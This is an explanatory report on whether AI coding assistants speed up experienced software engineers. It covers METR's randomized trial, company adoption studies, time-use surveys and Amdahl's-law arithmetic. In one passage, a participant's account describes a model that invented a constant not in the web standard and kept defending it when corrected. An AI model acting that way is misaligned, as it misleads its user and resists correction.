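# How AI coding assistants affect the productivity of experienced software engineers

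## What is the disagreement about AI and experienced engineers?

How much AI coding assistants speed up experienced engineers is still disputed, and published estimates range from a slowdown to a threefold gain. These assistants are tools, built on large language models, that write or change program code. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used one, appeared in June 2022 and suggested the next few lines as an engineer typed. The assistants of 2026 can take an instruction in ordinary language, edit many files and run tests on the result. Many companies now buy them for all their engineers, and some have set targets for the extra output they expect.

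Engineers report large gains. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. A year earlier, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) had reported a METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Researchers with access to company data from 2026 have found more code shipped. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who took up either of two new tools that January merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (A pull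 request is a code change submitted for review; merging adds it to the main code.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer, and found that the company came close to that target in the tenth month.

Part of the disagreement comes from reporting results in different measures. If tasks take 19% longer, an engineer finishes about 16% fewer of them in the same hours. Merging 24% more pull requests means spending about 19% less time on each, and working three times as fast would cut the time by two thirds. These conversions hold only if hours and the size of the work stay the same, which is often not the case. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the added pull requests were larger than before, and extra working days accounted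 for up to a fifth of the increase.

Much of the remaining disagreement could be explained by differences in how engineers spend their time. AI may mainly reduce the work of writing code, so that progress then depends on design, review, and knowledge of what a system must not break. An engineer who spends most of the day writing code would gain a lot, while an equally skilled engineer who spends most of it on design and review would gain very little, and both could be describing their own work accurately.

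### From a request to a release

Software work usually starts with an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Once the team agrees on what it needs, an engineer makes the change on a separate branch of the code, where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The engineer saves progress in commits, which are bundles of related edits that can be undone, and then opens a pull request. A colleague reads it, may ask for changes, and merges it. From time to time the team packages the merged code as a numbered release.

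Before writing code, an engineer has to understand the existing code and what the request requires, then choose a design. Testing comes afterward, and a failed test often sends the engineer back to the design. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers about six core tasks: designing, writing, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), testing, debugging and reviewing. By April 2025, 82% felt they spent less time writing code with an assistant. Reviewing was the only task they rated, on average, as taking more time, and only slightly more. These are the engineers' impressions, since nobody timed the work.

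A small example shows why the parts of the job need separate names. Suppose an online shop sends requests to other computers and sometimes gets no reply within the time limit, so someone asks for an automatic retry. The code is a short loop that sends the request, waits, and sends it again if no reply arrives. An engineer can write it in minutes and an assistant in seconds. "Typing" here means producing code like this, including recalling syntax and library calls, once the engineer has settled what it must do.

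Retrying a request that sets a product's stock level to 12 is harmless, because the level is 12 however often the request arrives, but retrying a request that charges a customer's card may charge it twice. After a timeout, the sender doesn't know whether the server acted on the request or whether repeating it is safe. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that writes technical standards for the internet, covers this case.

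The usual remedy is a unique key. Stripe's *Because nobody likes being charged twice* explains that the shop generates a key before it requests the payment and sends the same key with every retry, so that Stripe returns the original response instead of making a new charge. The code must generate the key outside the retry loop, because a key generated inside it would change with each attempt and no longer prevent duplicate charges. The engineer must also choose how long to wait between attempts, because a struggling server will get worse if all its clients retry at the same moment. The code library in Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* therefore waits longer after each failure and varies the delay. These are design decisions, which concern what to build, how the parts fit together, and which trade-offs to accept.

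Constraint knowledge is harder to see. It means knowing what a system must not break, including rules and reasons that nobody has written down. Stripe recognises a key for 24 hours. Suppose the shop queues failed payments, and staff sometimes restart the queue after a weekend. A retry on Monday would then count as a new charge. The loop's code doesn't show this problem, and the obvious test, in which the first attempt fails outright and the next succeeds, would pass. An engineer who has looked after the shop's payments for years may spot the danger at once, while a newcomer may write the loop just as quickly and miss it. An assistant can help here only if the fact about the queue is recorded somewhere it can read.

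### The tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents

Four generations of tools have followed one another since 2022. The dates below come from Demirer and colleagues.

| Generation | Available from | What the engineer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | June 2022 | Types, and accepts or ignores suggested lines | GitHub Copilot at launch |
| Chat | November 2022; inside code editors from September 2023 | Asks questions and copies or adapts the answers | ChatGPT |
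| Interactive coding agent | Early 2025 | Gives an instruction, then watches, corrects and approves while the agent edits files and runs commands | Cursor, Claude Code |
| Autonomous coding agent | May 2025 | Hands over a whole task and later reviews a finished pull request | GitHub's Copilot agent, OpenAI Codex |

The line between interactive and autonomous agents has blurred, since Claude Code and Codex can work either way. Engineers also tend to keep older tools when they add new ones. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised coding activity, and that interactive agents and then autonomous agents each raised it further. They did not study chat separately.

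Any estimate therefore depends on which tools the comparison group was using. The Microsoft engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years, with autocomplete, chat and later an agent mode. The 24% measures what they gained by adding a command-line agent, so the gain over working with no AI could be larger. Becker and colleagues did compare AI with no AI, but they did so between February and June 2025, when the developers mostly used Cursor with models much weaker than later ones. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

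In late 2026 a strong agent can often finish, without help, a software task that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled "created by AI" had already risen from near zero to about 90% by April. The research group Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

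### What "experienced" means

Researchers use "experienced" to mean at least five different things. One is years of programming, which is the easiest to collect. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at one technology company, 42% of whom had more than 20 years in software. Another is job grade, which reflects the scope of a person's role. Murphy-Hill and colleagues took it from Microsoft's personnel records and recorded years at the company separately, which is sensible, since a new hire may hold a senior grade.

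Familiarity with the code is separate from general programming experience. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues had typically programmed for more than a decade, but they stood out for their experience with the project they were working on, which averaged five years and 1,500 commits. Finally, there is expertise at the task. A payments specialist who has to write a graphics routine is a beginner at that task, even in a familiar codebase.

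The retry example shows that an engineer can have one kind of experience without another. A veteran who joined the shop on Monday knows from long practice that repeating a card charge is dangerous but has never heard of the weekend queue, while a junior colleague with two years on the shop's payments may know all about the queue and nothing about keys. Neither kind of experience implies experience with AI assistants. Respondents to METR's survey averaged 12 years of programming but only seven months with coding agents.

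### Kinds of evidence

Randomized trials give the strongest evidence of AI's effect because chance decides which tasks or people get it, so other differences average out. But trials are expensive and need people who will work without AI. In a later trial by METR, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which skews the sample against the tasks on which AI helps most.

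Company records cover far more real work than any trial. He and colleagues studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company. But the tools were not assigned at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' benefit. He and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares each developer's change in output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This method removes lasting differences between developers, but not the effects of coincidences, such as an engineer taking up an agent in the same week as an easier project.

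Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

Session logs, the transcripts of what an engineer asked an agent to do and what it did, give much finer detail, but someone must still estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members in January 2026. These estimates apply only to tasks that people chose to give to the agent, and the analyst thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

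Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether the extra work was worth doing. METR's survey asked separately about AI's effect on speed and value, and the median answers were 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster, even though the project doesn't need one. But respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI, and nobody can check their estimates because that month never happened.

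Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports and found 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes. The typical study used about five. Some studies report even completion time, the most obvious marker, as measured minutes or a percentage change, while others report it as agreement with a questionnaire statement or a theme from interviews. Two such studies can both find that work got faster, but the sizes of the speedups can't be compared. Some questionnaires cannot detect harm, because a person who disagrees with "My productivity is improved" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

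Results also differ by how productivity was measured. Among studies explicitly about productivity, 71% of the results based on people's perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, partly because some papers contributed several results. It also counts only the direction of each effect, not its size.

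The 27 papers explicitly about productivity mention 44 factors that might explain why their results differ, but the median paper discusses only one, and 21 of the 44 come from the trial by Becker and colleagues alone. Developer experience comes up most often, in six papers. Junior developers mostly appear to become more productive. For senior developers, the findings include smaller gains, no significant effect, a decline, and in one study a benefit that only experienced developers saw. Some of this variation may come from how studies define experience, since one that sorts people by job grade and one that sorts them by years of programming can put the same engineer in different groups.

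## How much of an engineer's work is typing code?

If AI mainly removes typing, it can save at most the time engineers used to spend typing. Many engineers answer claims of large gains by saying that typing was never the bottleneck. This argument is much older than AI coding assistants, and its best-known version is Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

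### Accidental and essential difficulty

Brooks divided the difficulty of building software into two parts. The essential part lies in the ideas that make up a program (its data, its algorithms, and how they fit together), which are the same in any programming language. The accidental part comes from the tools of the time, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. "Accidental" is used here in Aristotle's sense of something that accompanies a thing without belonging to its nature. In the online shop's automatic retry, the syntax of the loop is accidental, but the need to tell a repeated payment from a new one is essential because a correct version in any language would have to meet it.

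Brooks gave several reasons why the essential part stays hard. One is that software has to fit other systems, whose rules are often arbitrary. The shop can't change Stripe's 24-hour limit on keys, however well it redesigns its own code.

Earlier breakthroughs had reduced the accidental part. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine instructions, with raising productivity at least fivefold. But each gain leaves less accidental work to remove. Removing all of it would raise productivity tenfold if it took nine tenths of all effort, but would only double productivity if it took half. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time by 1986, and that no easier way of expressing programs could therefore bring a large gain. He did not measure how the time was divided.

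Brooks's argument also covers only tools that help programmers express what they have already decided. He did consider tools that would generate a program from a statement of the problem, but he thought they would work only in special cases such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and programmers already know many good methods. Coding agents now generate ordinary software this way. An agent told to add an automatic retry will choose the waiting times and may add a key unprompted, and some of that is essential work in Brooks's sense. So his division between essential and accidental work doesn't separate what AI can do from what it can't, although his arithmetic still applies to whatever work AI doesn't do.

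### How engineers spend their time

Estimates of how much working time goes into writing code run from 5% to more than 60%, largely because researchers count different things. Pressing keys takes the least time. Editing code takes a little longer because it includes short pauses, and typing takes longer still because it also includes recalling syntax and looking up library calls. Many surveys define "coding" even more broadly, to include reading or fixing code.

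The 5% comes from *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018), which recorded the keystrokes, mouse actions and programs used by 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies over two weeks. Comprehension, which meant reading code or documents and working out what they did, took 58% of the time. Moving between files and web pages took 24%, editing code 5%, and everything else 13%. The logs cover 3,148 hours, or about 40 hours per person, so developers spent around 12 minutes a day editing code on average. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones did.

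Time spent editing leaves out part of the work of writing code, such as searching the web for the right function. Such searches were common. Xia and colleagues examined 200 stretches of comprehension that each lasted more than 20 minutes, and found that developers had lost time rewording web searches in 42% of them. An assistant can now directly answer many of the questions that developers searched for.

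Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *The Work Life of Developers*, used monitoring software to track 20 developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, who had 14 years of professional experience on average. Coding, which included reading and navigating code, took 21% of their time, about an hour and a half a day. Email took 14.5%, work-related browsing 11.4%, planned meetings 6.5% and reviewing other people's code 1.3%. The software probably missed some meetings, and it could not classify the 12% of time that developers spent connected to other machines. It also counted about 16,000 keystrokes per person per day, including those in emails, which would take 80 minutes at an ordinary typing speed of 40 words a minute.

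Surveys give similar figures for coding. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, collected 5,971 reports from Microsoft developers on how they spent their workday. On a typical day, coding took 17% of the time, meetings 15%, fixing bugs 14%, email 10%, testing 8% and reviewing code 5%. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) lists these shares alongside answers from 192 engineers in spring 2020, who put coding at 18% and, two weeks later, at 20%.

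A later Microsoft survey found that developers spent less of their time coding. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked developers in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five workdays. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, communication and meetings 12%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. The figure for coding is low partly because refactoring and writing tests were counted separately. Only 8% of the people invited gave complete answers, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive that may have displaced other work. Still, data from code editors give a similar figure. In Software.com's *Global Code Time Report*, the median developer actively codes for 55 minutes on a Wednesday, the busiest day, which is about 11% of eight hours.

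The newest figures are higher. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, observed 22 developers at the German software company SAP, who reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. The sample is small, and the study took place while GitHub Copilot was still spreading through the company, so the figures don't describe engineers who hand whole tasks to agents. The highest estimate, more than 60% of working time, comes from a 2025 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which counted activities such as debugging and refactoring as coding.

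### The ceiling on the gain

Amdahl's law turns these shares into a limit on what AI can achieve. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. Let *p* be the share of an engineer's time that a tool affects, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the affected part now takes *p*/*s*. The engineer can therefore do more work in the same hours by the factor

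gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the gain approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*). Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain corresponds to *p* = 0.9.

If an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI removes all 8, the same work takes 32 hours and the gain is 40/32 = 1.25. If AI makes writing code ten times as fast, the gain is already 1.22, so tools that write code even faster would add almost nothing. Speeding up other work adds much more. If AI removes the 8 hours of writing code and also halves 12 hours of reading, debugging and testing, the week's work takes 26 hours and the gain is 40/26 = 1.54.

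Writers who use Amdahl's law sometimes confuse time saved with output gained. Dubach, in a blog post, says writing code is 25–35% of software work and concludes that removing it would improve the whole by at most 15–25%. By the law, removing it would cut total time by 25–35% and raise output by 33–54%.

| Source | What counts as writing code | Share of time | Gain if AI removed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
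| Xia and colleagues | Editing code, in computer logs | 5% | 1.05 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding new features, by self-report | 11% | 1.12 |
| Meyer, Barr and colleagues | Coding, by self-report | 17% | 1.20 |
| Meyer, Barton and colleagues | Editing, reading and navigating code, in computer logs | 21% | 1.27 |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | Writing code, by self-report | 29% | 1.41 |
| JetBrains, in *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, debugging, refactoring and similar work, by self-report | over 60% | over 2.5 |

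Only the ceiling that counts debugging and refactoring as coding is close to the threefold gain that the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey. To work three times as fast, an engineer would have to save about 27 hours of a 40-hour week. The 24% increase in pull requests that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found at Microsoft is almost the ceiling for someone who writes code for 8 hours a week, and those engineers had already had access to Copilot for years. Either the new agents helped with more than typing, or some of the extra pull requests came from elsewhere, such as longer hours or smaller changes.

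### How much more than typing AI affects

The time savings reported in Atlassian's research are hard to explain by faster typing alone. The company's *How AI is changing developer workflows* reports that developers spend 16% of their time writing code, which is 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. But in its 2025 research, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. If the 6.4 hours is what remained after AI had sped up their coding, they would once have spent over 16 hours a week on it, or about 40% of their time, which is more than any study of writing code alone has found. So AI must be saving these developers a good deal of time on other work, unless they overestimate the savings. Respondents to the survey in *Knowledge Activation* reported a mean saving of only 2.6 hours a week, a productivity gain of 1.07x, which faster typing could fully explain.

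AI has the most room to save time on reading. In Xia and colleagues' logs, comprehension and navigation together took 82% of the time. Cutting that by a quarter would make the work about 1.26 times as fast, compared with 1.05 times for eliminating editing entirely. In *It was never about typing*, the blogger 0x4d44 describes giving Google's Gemini 2.5 the source code of OpenSSL, an encryption library of about 70,000 lines, and getting a plausible diagram of its architecture in 70 seconds. The blogger warned that the diagram might contain errors but found it good enough to start navigating the code. Amdahl's *p* therefore includes at least some of the time an engineer spends getting to know unfamiliar code.

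Agents also debug and test. In the retry example, an agent can find every place where the shop sends payment requests, write the loop, simulate a server that stops replying, and correct its own mistakes when a test fails. Engineers once did all of these steps by hand, and only writing the loop is typing. Agents can also work while the engineer does something else, which is how some contributors to the Codex repository could merge more than a day's worth of work in a day, according to Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate.

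The formula leaves out the work that AI adds. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' spending on AI measures, includes a survey about the drawbacks of coding agents. In the survey, 21% of answers mentioned the effort of prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying the output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. If AI removes 8 hours of writing code but adds 5 hours of instructing and checking, the speedup falls from 40/32 = 1.25 to 40/37 = 1.08. If it adds more than 8 hours, the engineer is slower with AI than without it.

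People who build coding agents describe a similar shift. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 of them, held between February and May 2026. Most worked at large technology companies, and most used agents in their own work. As code took less effort to produce, they noticed how much effort went into requirements, coordination and deployment, and they spent more of their time reviewing generated code and evaluating their agents. One said that writing code had never been the slow part. The researchers then surveyed 80 other builders, most of whom agreed with this account. These people know the tools well and have good reason to think highly of them, which makes their support for the old argument more convincing. But agents are unusually hard to evaluate, so engineers who build other software may see less of their time shift to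 checking.

### When engineers change what they work on

Amdahl's law compares the time the same work takes before and after a speedup. Engineers who save time usually change what they work on, so the size of the gain depends on how it is measured.

Suppose an engineer spends a 40-hour week on four changes to a payment system and one dashboard, and each job takes 8 hours. Writing code takes 1 hour of each payment change and 7 hours of the dashboard, or 11 hours in all. If AI removes this work completely, the same five jobs take 29 hours, a speedup of 40/29 = 1.38. But if the engineer uses the 11 spare hours to build more dashboards, which now take 1 hour each, the week's output is 4 payment changes and 12 dashboards. That would have taken 128 hours without AI, so by that count the engineer is working 3.2 times as fast.

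Both numbers are correct, and the increase in value probably lies between them. The 11 extra dashboards must have been worth something, or the engineer wouldn't have bothered with them. But they can't have been worth 8 hours each, or the engineer would have made time for them before. The gap between speed and value in METR's survey would fit this pattern even if every respondent had judged accurately.

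Many engineers seem to take on different work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that of 74 agent users who gave a substantive answer about their agent's main value, 31% named speed on their usual tasks, 30% named work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies, and 24% named exploration and a wider range of things worth attempting. Engineers Atlassian interviewed said that faster work had led to more projects at once, not shorter days. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on studies in which developers released more software but also worked longer. The longer hours alone would make output grow faster than productivity.

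Engineers may also spend the time they save on more coding. The developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues in 2024 wanted to spend 20% of their week coding, almost twice as much as they did, and 15% on design instead of 6%. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combines a survey with logs from developers' editors, suggests that some developers now do more coding. In the survey, 56.5% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent coding, and 14.5% said it had increased it. But in the logs, the number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 a month for developers who didn't use AI. Developers chose whether to use AI, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

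Engineers shift time toward testing as well as reviewing, rather than simply swapping writing for reviewing. Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same engineers twice and found that 42% had moved toward spending more time on testing and 40% toward more on reviewing. Only 8% both cut their writing time and increased their reviewing time between the surveys, partly because most had already cut their writing time before the first survey.

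### Whether cheap code speeds up design

0x4d44, a blogger, agrees that typing was rarely the bottleneck, but argues that engineers' whole way of working developed around code being hard to produce. Teams plan carefully because mistakes take so much work to fix, and they modify old programs because writing new ones takes even more. When code is easy to produce, they can experiment more freely. The blogger once set out to modify an existing tool, found that starting again was faster, and kept the idea and architecture while generating new code.

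Brooks thought that deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part of the job, and that clients could not fully specify what they wanted until they had tried some versions of it. He therefore listed rapid prototyping among the few promising ways to reduce the essential difficulty. If prototypes take almost no time or effort to make, a tool that only writes code can also shorten design. An engineer who can't decide how long the shop should wait between retries could ask an agent for three versions, run each against a simulated outage, and compare the results the same afternoon. The trials replace some of the thinking the engineer would otherwise have done in advance. How much they can replace depends on how easily coding can substitute for design, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The simple form of Amdahl's law leaves this out.

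Prototypes help less with constraint knowledge because, as Brooks observed, they usually cover the main case and skip the exceptions. None of the three versions would reveal that staff sometimes restart the payment queue after a weekend, unless someone who knew about the restarts had included them in the simulation.

An essay on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, disagrees with people who say that coding was never the problem. It argues that coding was at least part of the problem and that this part has shrunk. But the writer thinks that understanding code now takes more effort. Programmers who write code themselves learn how it works along the way, which fits the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. They have to study generated code afterward, and most find it harder to read someone else's code than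 to write their own. If this adds 4 hours to the 32 that the engineer in the earlier example spends on other work, the gain from removing all 8 hours of writing code falls from 1.25 to 40/36 = 1.11. To limit the extra work, the writer recommends accepting generated code in small steps and rejecting whatever the system doesn't need.

0x4d44 and the htmx writer mostly have different software in mind. 0x4d44 wonders whether code might become like a toaster, which people replace when it breaks. Nobody has to understand a prototype the team will throw away next week, and the shop could treat its dashboards similarly. The htmx writer is thinking mainly of critical systems. If an agent rewrote the shop's payment code from scratch every few months, someone would have to check each time that a retry still couldn't charge a customer twice.

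## Did AI speed up experienced developers working on code they knew?

AI can save an engineer hours of typing and still slow them down, if instructing it and checking its output take longer than the typing would have. METR has twice timed experienced developers doing similar work with and without AI on their own open-source projects. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and tasks seemed to take less time with AI. But by then many developers refused to work without it, and METR considers the new data unreliable.

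### How the early-2025 trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited regular contributors to well-known projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main Haskell compiler. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers chose the tasks from work they already wanted to do, such as bug fixes, new features and refactoring. METR asked them to split anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. If they had known the result first, they could have put easier tasks in one group.

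On 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in interactive agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks they could use search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available. In the recordings that METR checked, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

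Developers timed their own work, including understanding the task, writing and testing the code, preparing the pull request, and making any changes the reviewer asked for. They counted only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. They also recorded their screens as a check on the times they reported.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but some of that was bad luck with the coin. The developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others, so they were probably a little harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

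log(*T*) = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log(*F*) + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *ε* is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The formula includes *F* to account for difficulty, so *β* measures the effect of allowing AI on tasks that developers expected to be equally hard. Because the formula uses logarithms, the percentage change in completion time is e^*β* − 1. The estimate of *β* is about 0.17, so tasks took about 19% longer when developers could use AI, or about 119 minutes for a task that would take 100 without it.

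The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a very small slowdown to a severe one, but hardly with a speedup. When each developer's results are estimated separately, three quarters were slower with AI, though some of those estimates rest on very few tasks, in one case only two.

Becker and colleagues recalculated the result in several ways to see whether some feature of the experiment had produced it.

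| Version of the analysis | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | +21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Screen-recording time in place of reported time | +25% |
| An extra hour of post-review work for unreviewed tasks in one group | +14% or +23%, depending on the group |

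The slowdown appears in every row. The checks can't show whether other developers, on other projects, would have been slower too.

### Why tasks took longer

METR had people watch the screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The usable recordings cover 84 hours and 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time both on writing code and on reading or searching for information. They spent that time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it, and there were more periods with no activity on screen.

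Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. If those shares were typical, they come to about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. Those 16 minutes don't fully explain why the task took 19 minutes longer, especially since AI also saved some time on writing and reading. Prompting, idle time and other activities must account for the rest. AI reduced typing, as the explanation based on typing predicts, but it added more time than it saved.

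Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive about the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many causes separately, so these findings are tentative.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. They had usually spent time reading or testing the changes they rejected, and one developer spent at least an hour on a task before discarding everything and writing the code by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line.

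The effect of AI also seems to depend on how familiar developers are with the task, which can be new to them even in a codebase they know well. For about half of the tasks, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that kind of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. Some developers found AI very useful for tasks where they were beginners. One who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

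The evidence that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code comes from the developers' comments. One compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code a change belongs. Another said that the model had no way to identify which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. Developers also said that AI did worse in large and complicated code, sometimes editing unrelated parts of it. The only comparison with smaller projects comes from earlier trials, in which developers built small programs from scratch and were faster with AI, but those trials differed in other ways too.

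Strict standards for accepting code probably made this worse. In a preliminary test, Becker and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents work alone on tasks from some of the same projects. The agents often got the core function right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Some of this gap remained a year later. METR's *Notas de investigación* lists a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

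Becker and colleagues' fifth cause, over-optimism, explains why the developers kept using AI when it was slowing them down and nobody required it. They believed it was saving them time. On the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings (at least 33%), AI did not slow them down. The developers could tell fairly well which tasks suited AI, but they were wrong about its overall effect.

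Some of the ten possible causes with inconclusive evidence would change what the 19% slowdown means. Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but that difference could be due to chance, and more lines don't always mean more function. Developers who thought their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI made tasks less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Tasks done with AI needed an average of 15 minutes of further work after review, compared with 9 minutes for the others, but the difference was too small to show that developers had submitted worse code.

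Becker and colleagues found evidence against cheating as a cause of their result, since developers used AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't allowed. They also rejected five other explanations: unfamiliar editors, abandoned tasks, outdated models, the way they measured time, and their choice of statistical method.

### One participant's account

The maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, published an essay about taking part. The work took about 31 hours over a month of weekends in spring 2025. Much of it involved adding tests or turning official web standards into code, tasks that sound ideal for a language model.

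The agent often failed to follow the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. The maintainer kept improving the instructions until the agent wrote three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong in some strange way and the maintainer had to restart the session. The models tended to rely on older versions of web standards from their training data. One invented a numeric constant that wasn't in the standard and kept defending it when the maintainer objected. Agents also got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting file names.

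With AI, a performance problem that the maintainer had expected to take 30 minutes took over four hours, and a batch of tests forecast at one hour also took more than four. The maintainer first wondered whether this was bad luck, but noticed that forecasts for tasks without AI had also been badly wrong in both directions, and trusted the statistics over any single case. Repetitive work had felt more engaging with AI, like a game of getting the agent to finish without help. Without AI, the maintainer just wrote code in a project they knew well.

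The essay gives an ordinary, low-stakes example of constraint knowledge. The maintainer knew how jsdom's tests were laid out and spent hours enforcing that pattern, because a project of a million lines is easier to look after when similar files look alike. They blamed the slowdown mainly on the large existing codebase, their own expertise in it and the unreliability of the agents, and doubted that their inexperience with the tools had mattered much. For future work, they thought it more promising to give several agents detailed instructions and review each one's work while the others ran.

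### Objections to the trial

The study included only sixteen developers, and its interval begins at +2%, so a slightly wider one would include no effect. Becker and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in several ways. Most gave similar intervals, but one that allowed for the chance selection of developers as well as tasks gave somewhat wider ones. They do not claim that their participants represent most software developers, and they say the results are compatible with large speedups on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code.

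Many critics thought the developers hadn't learned to use the tool. All of them had used AI before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor, and METR's training was a half-hour call with occasional advice later. Becker and colleagues replied that developers who already knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as newcomers, and that leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference. They also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

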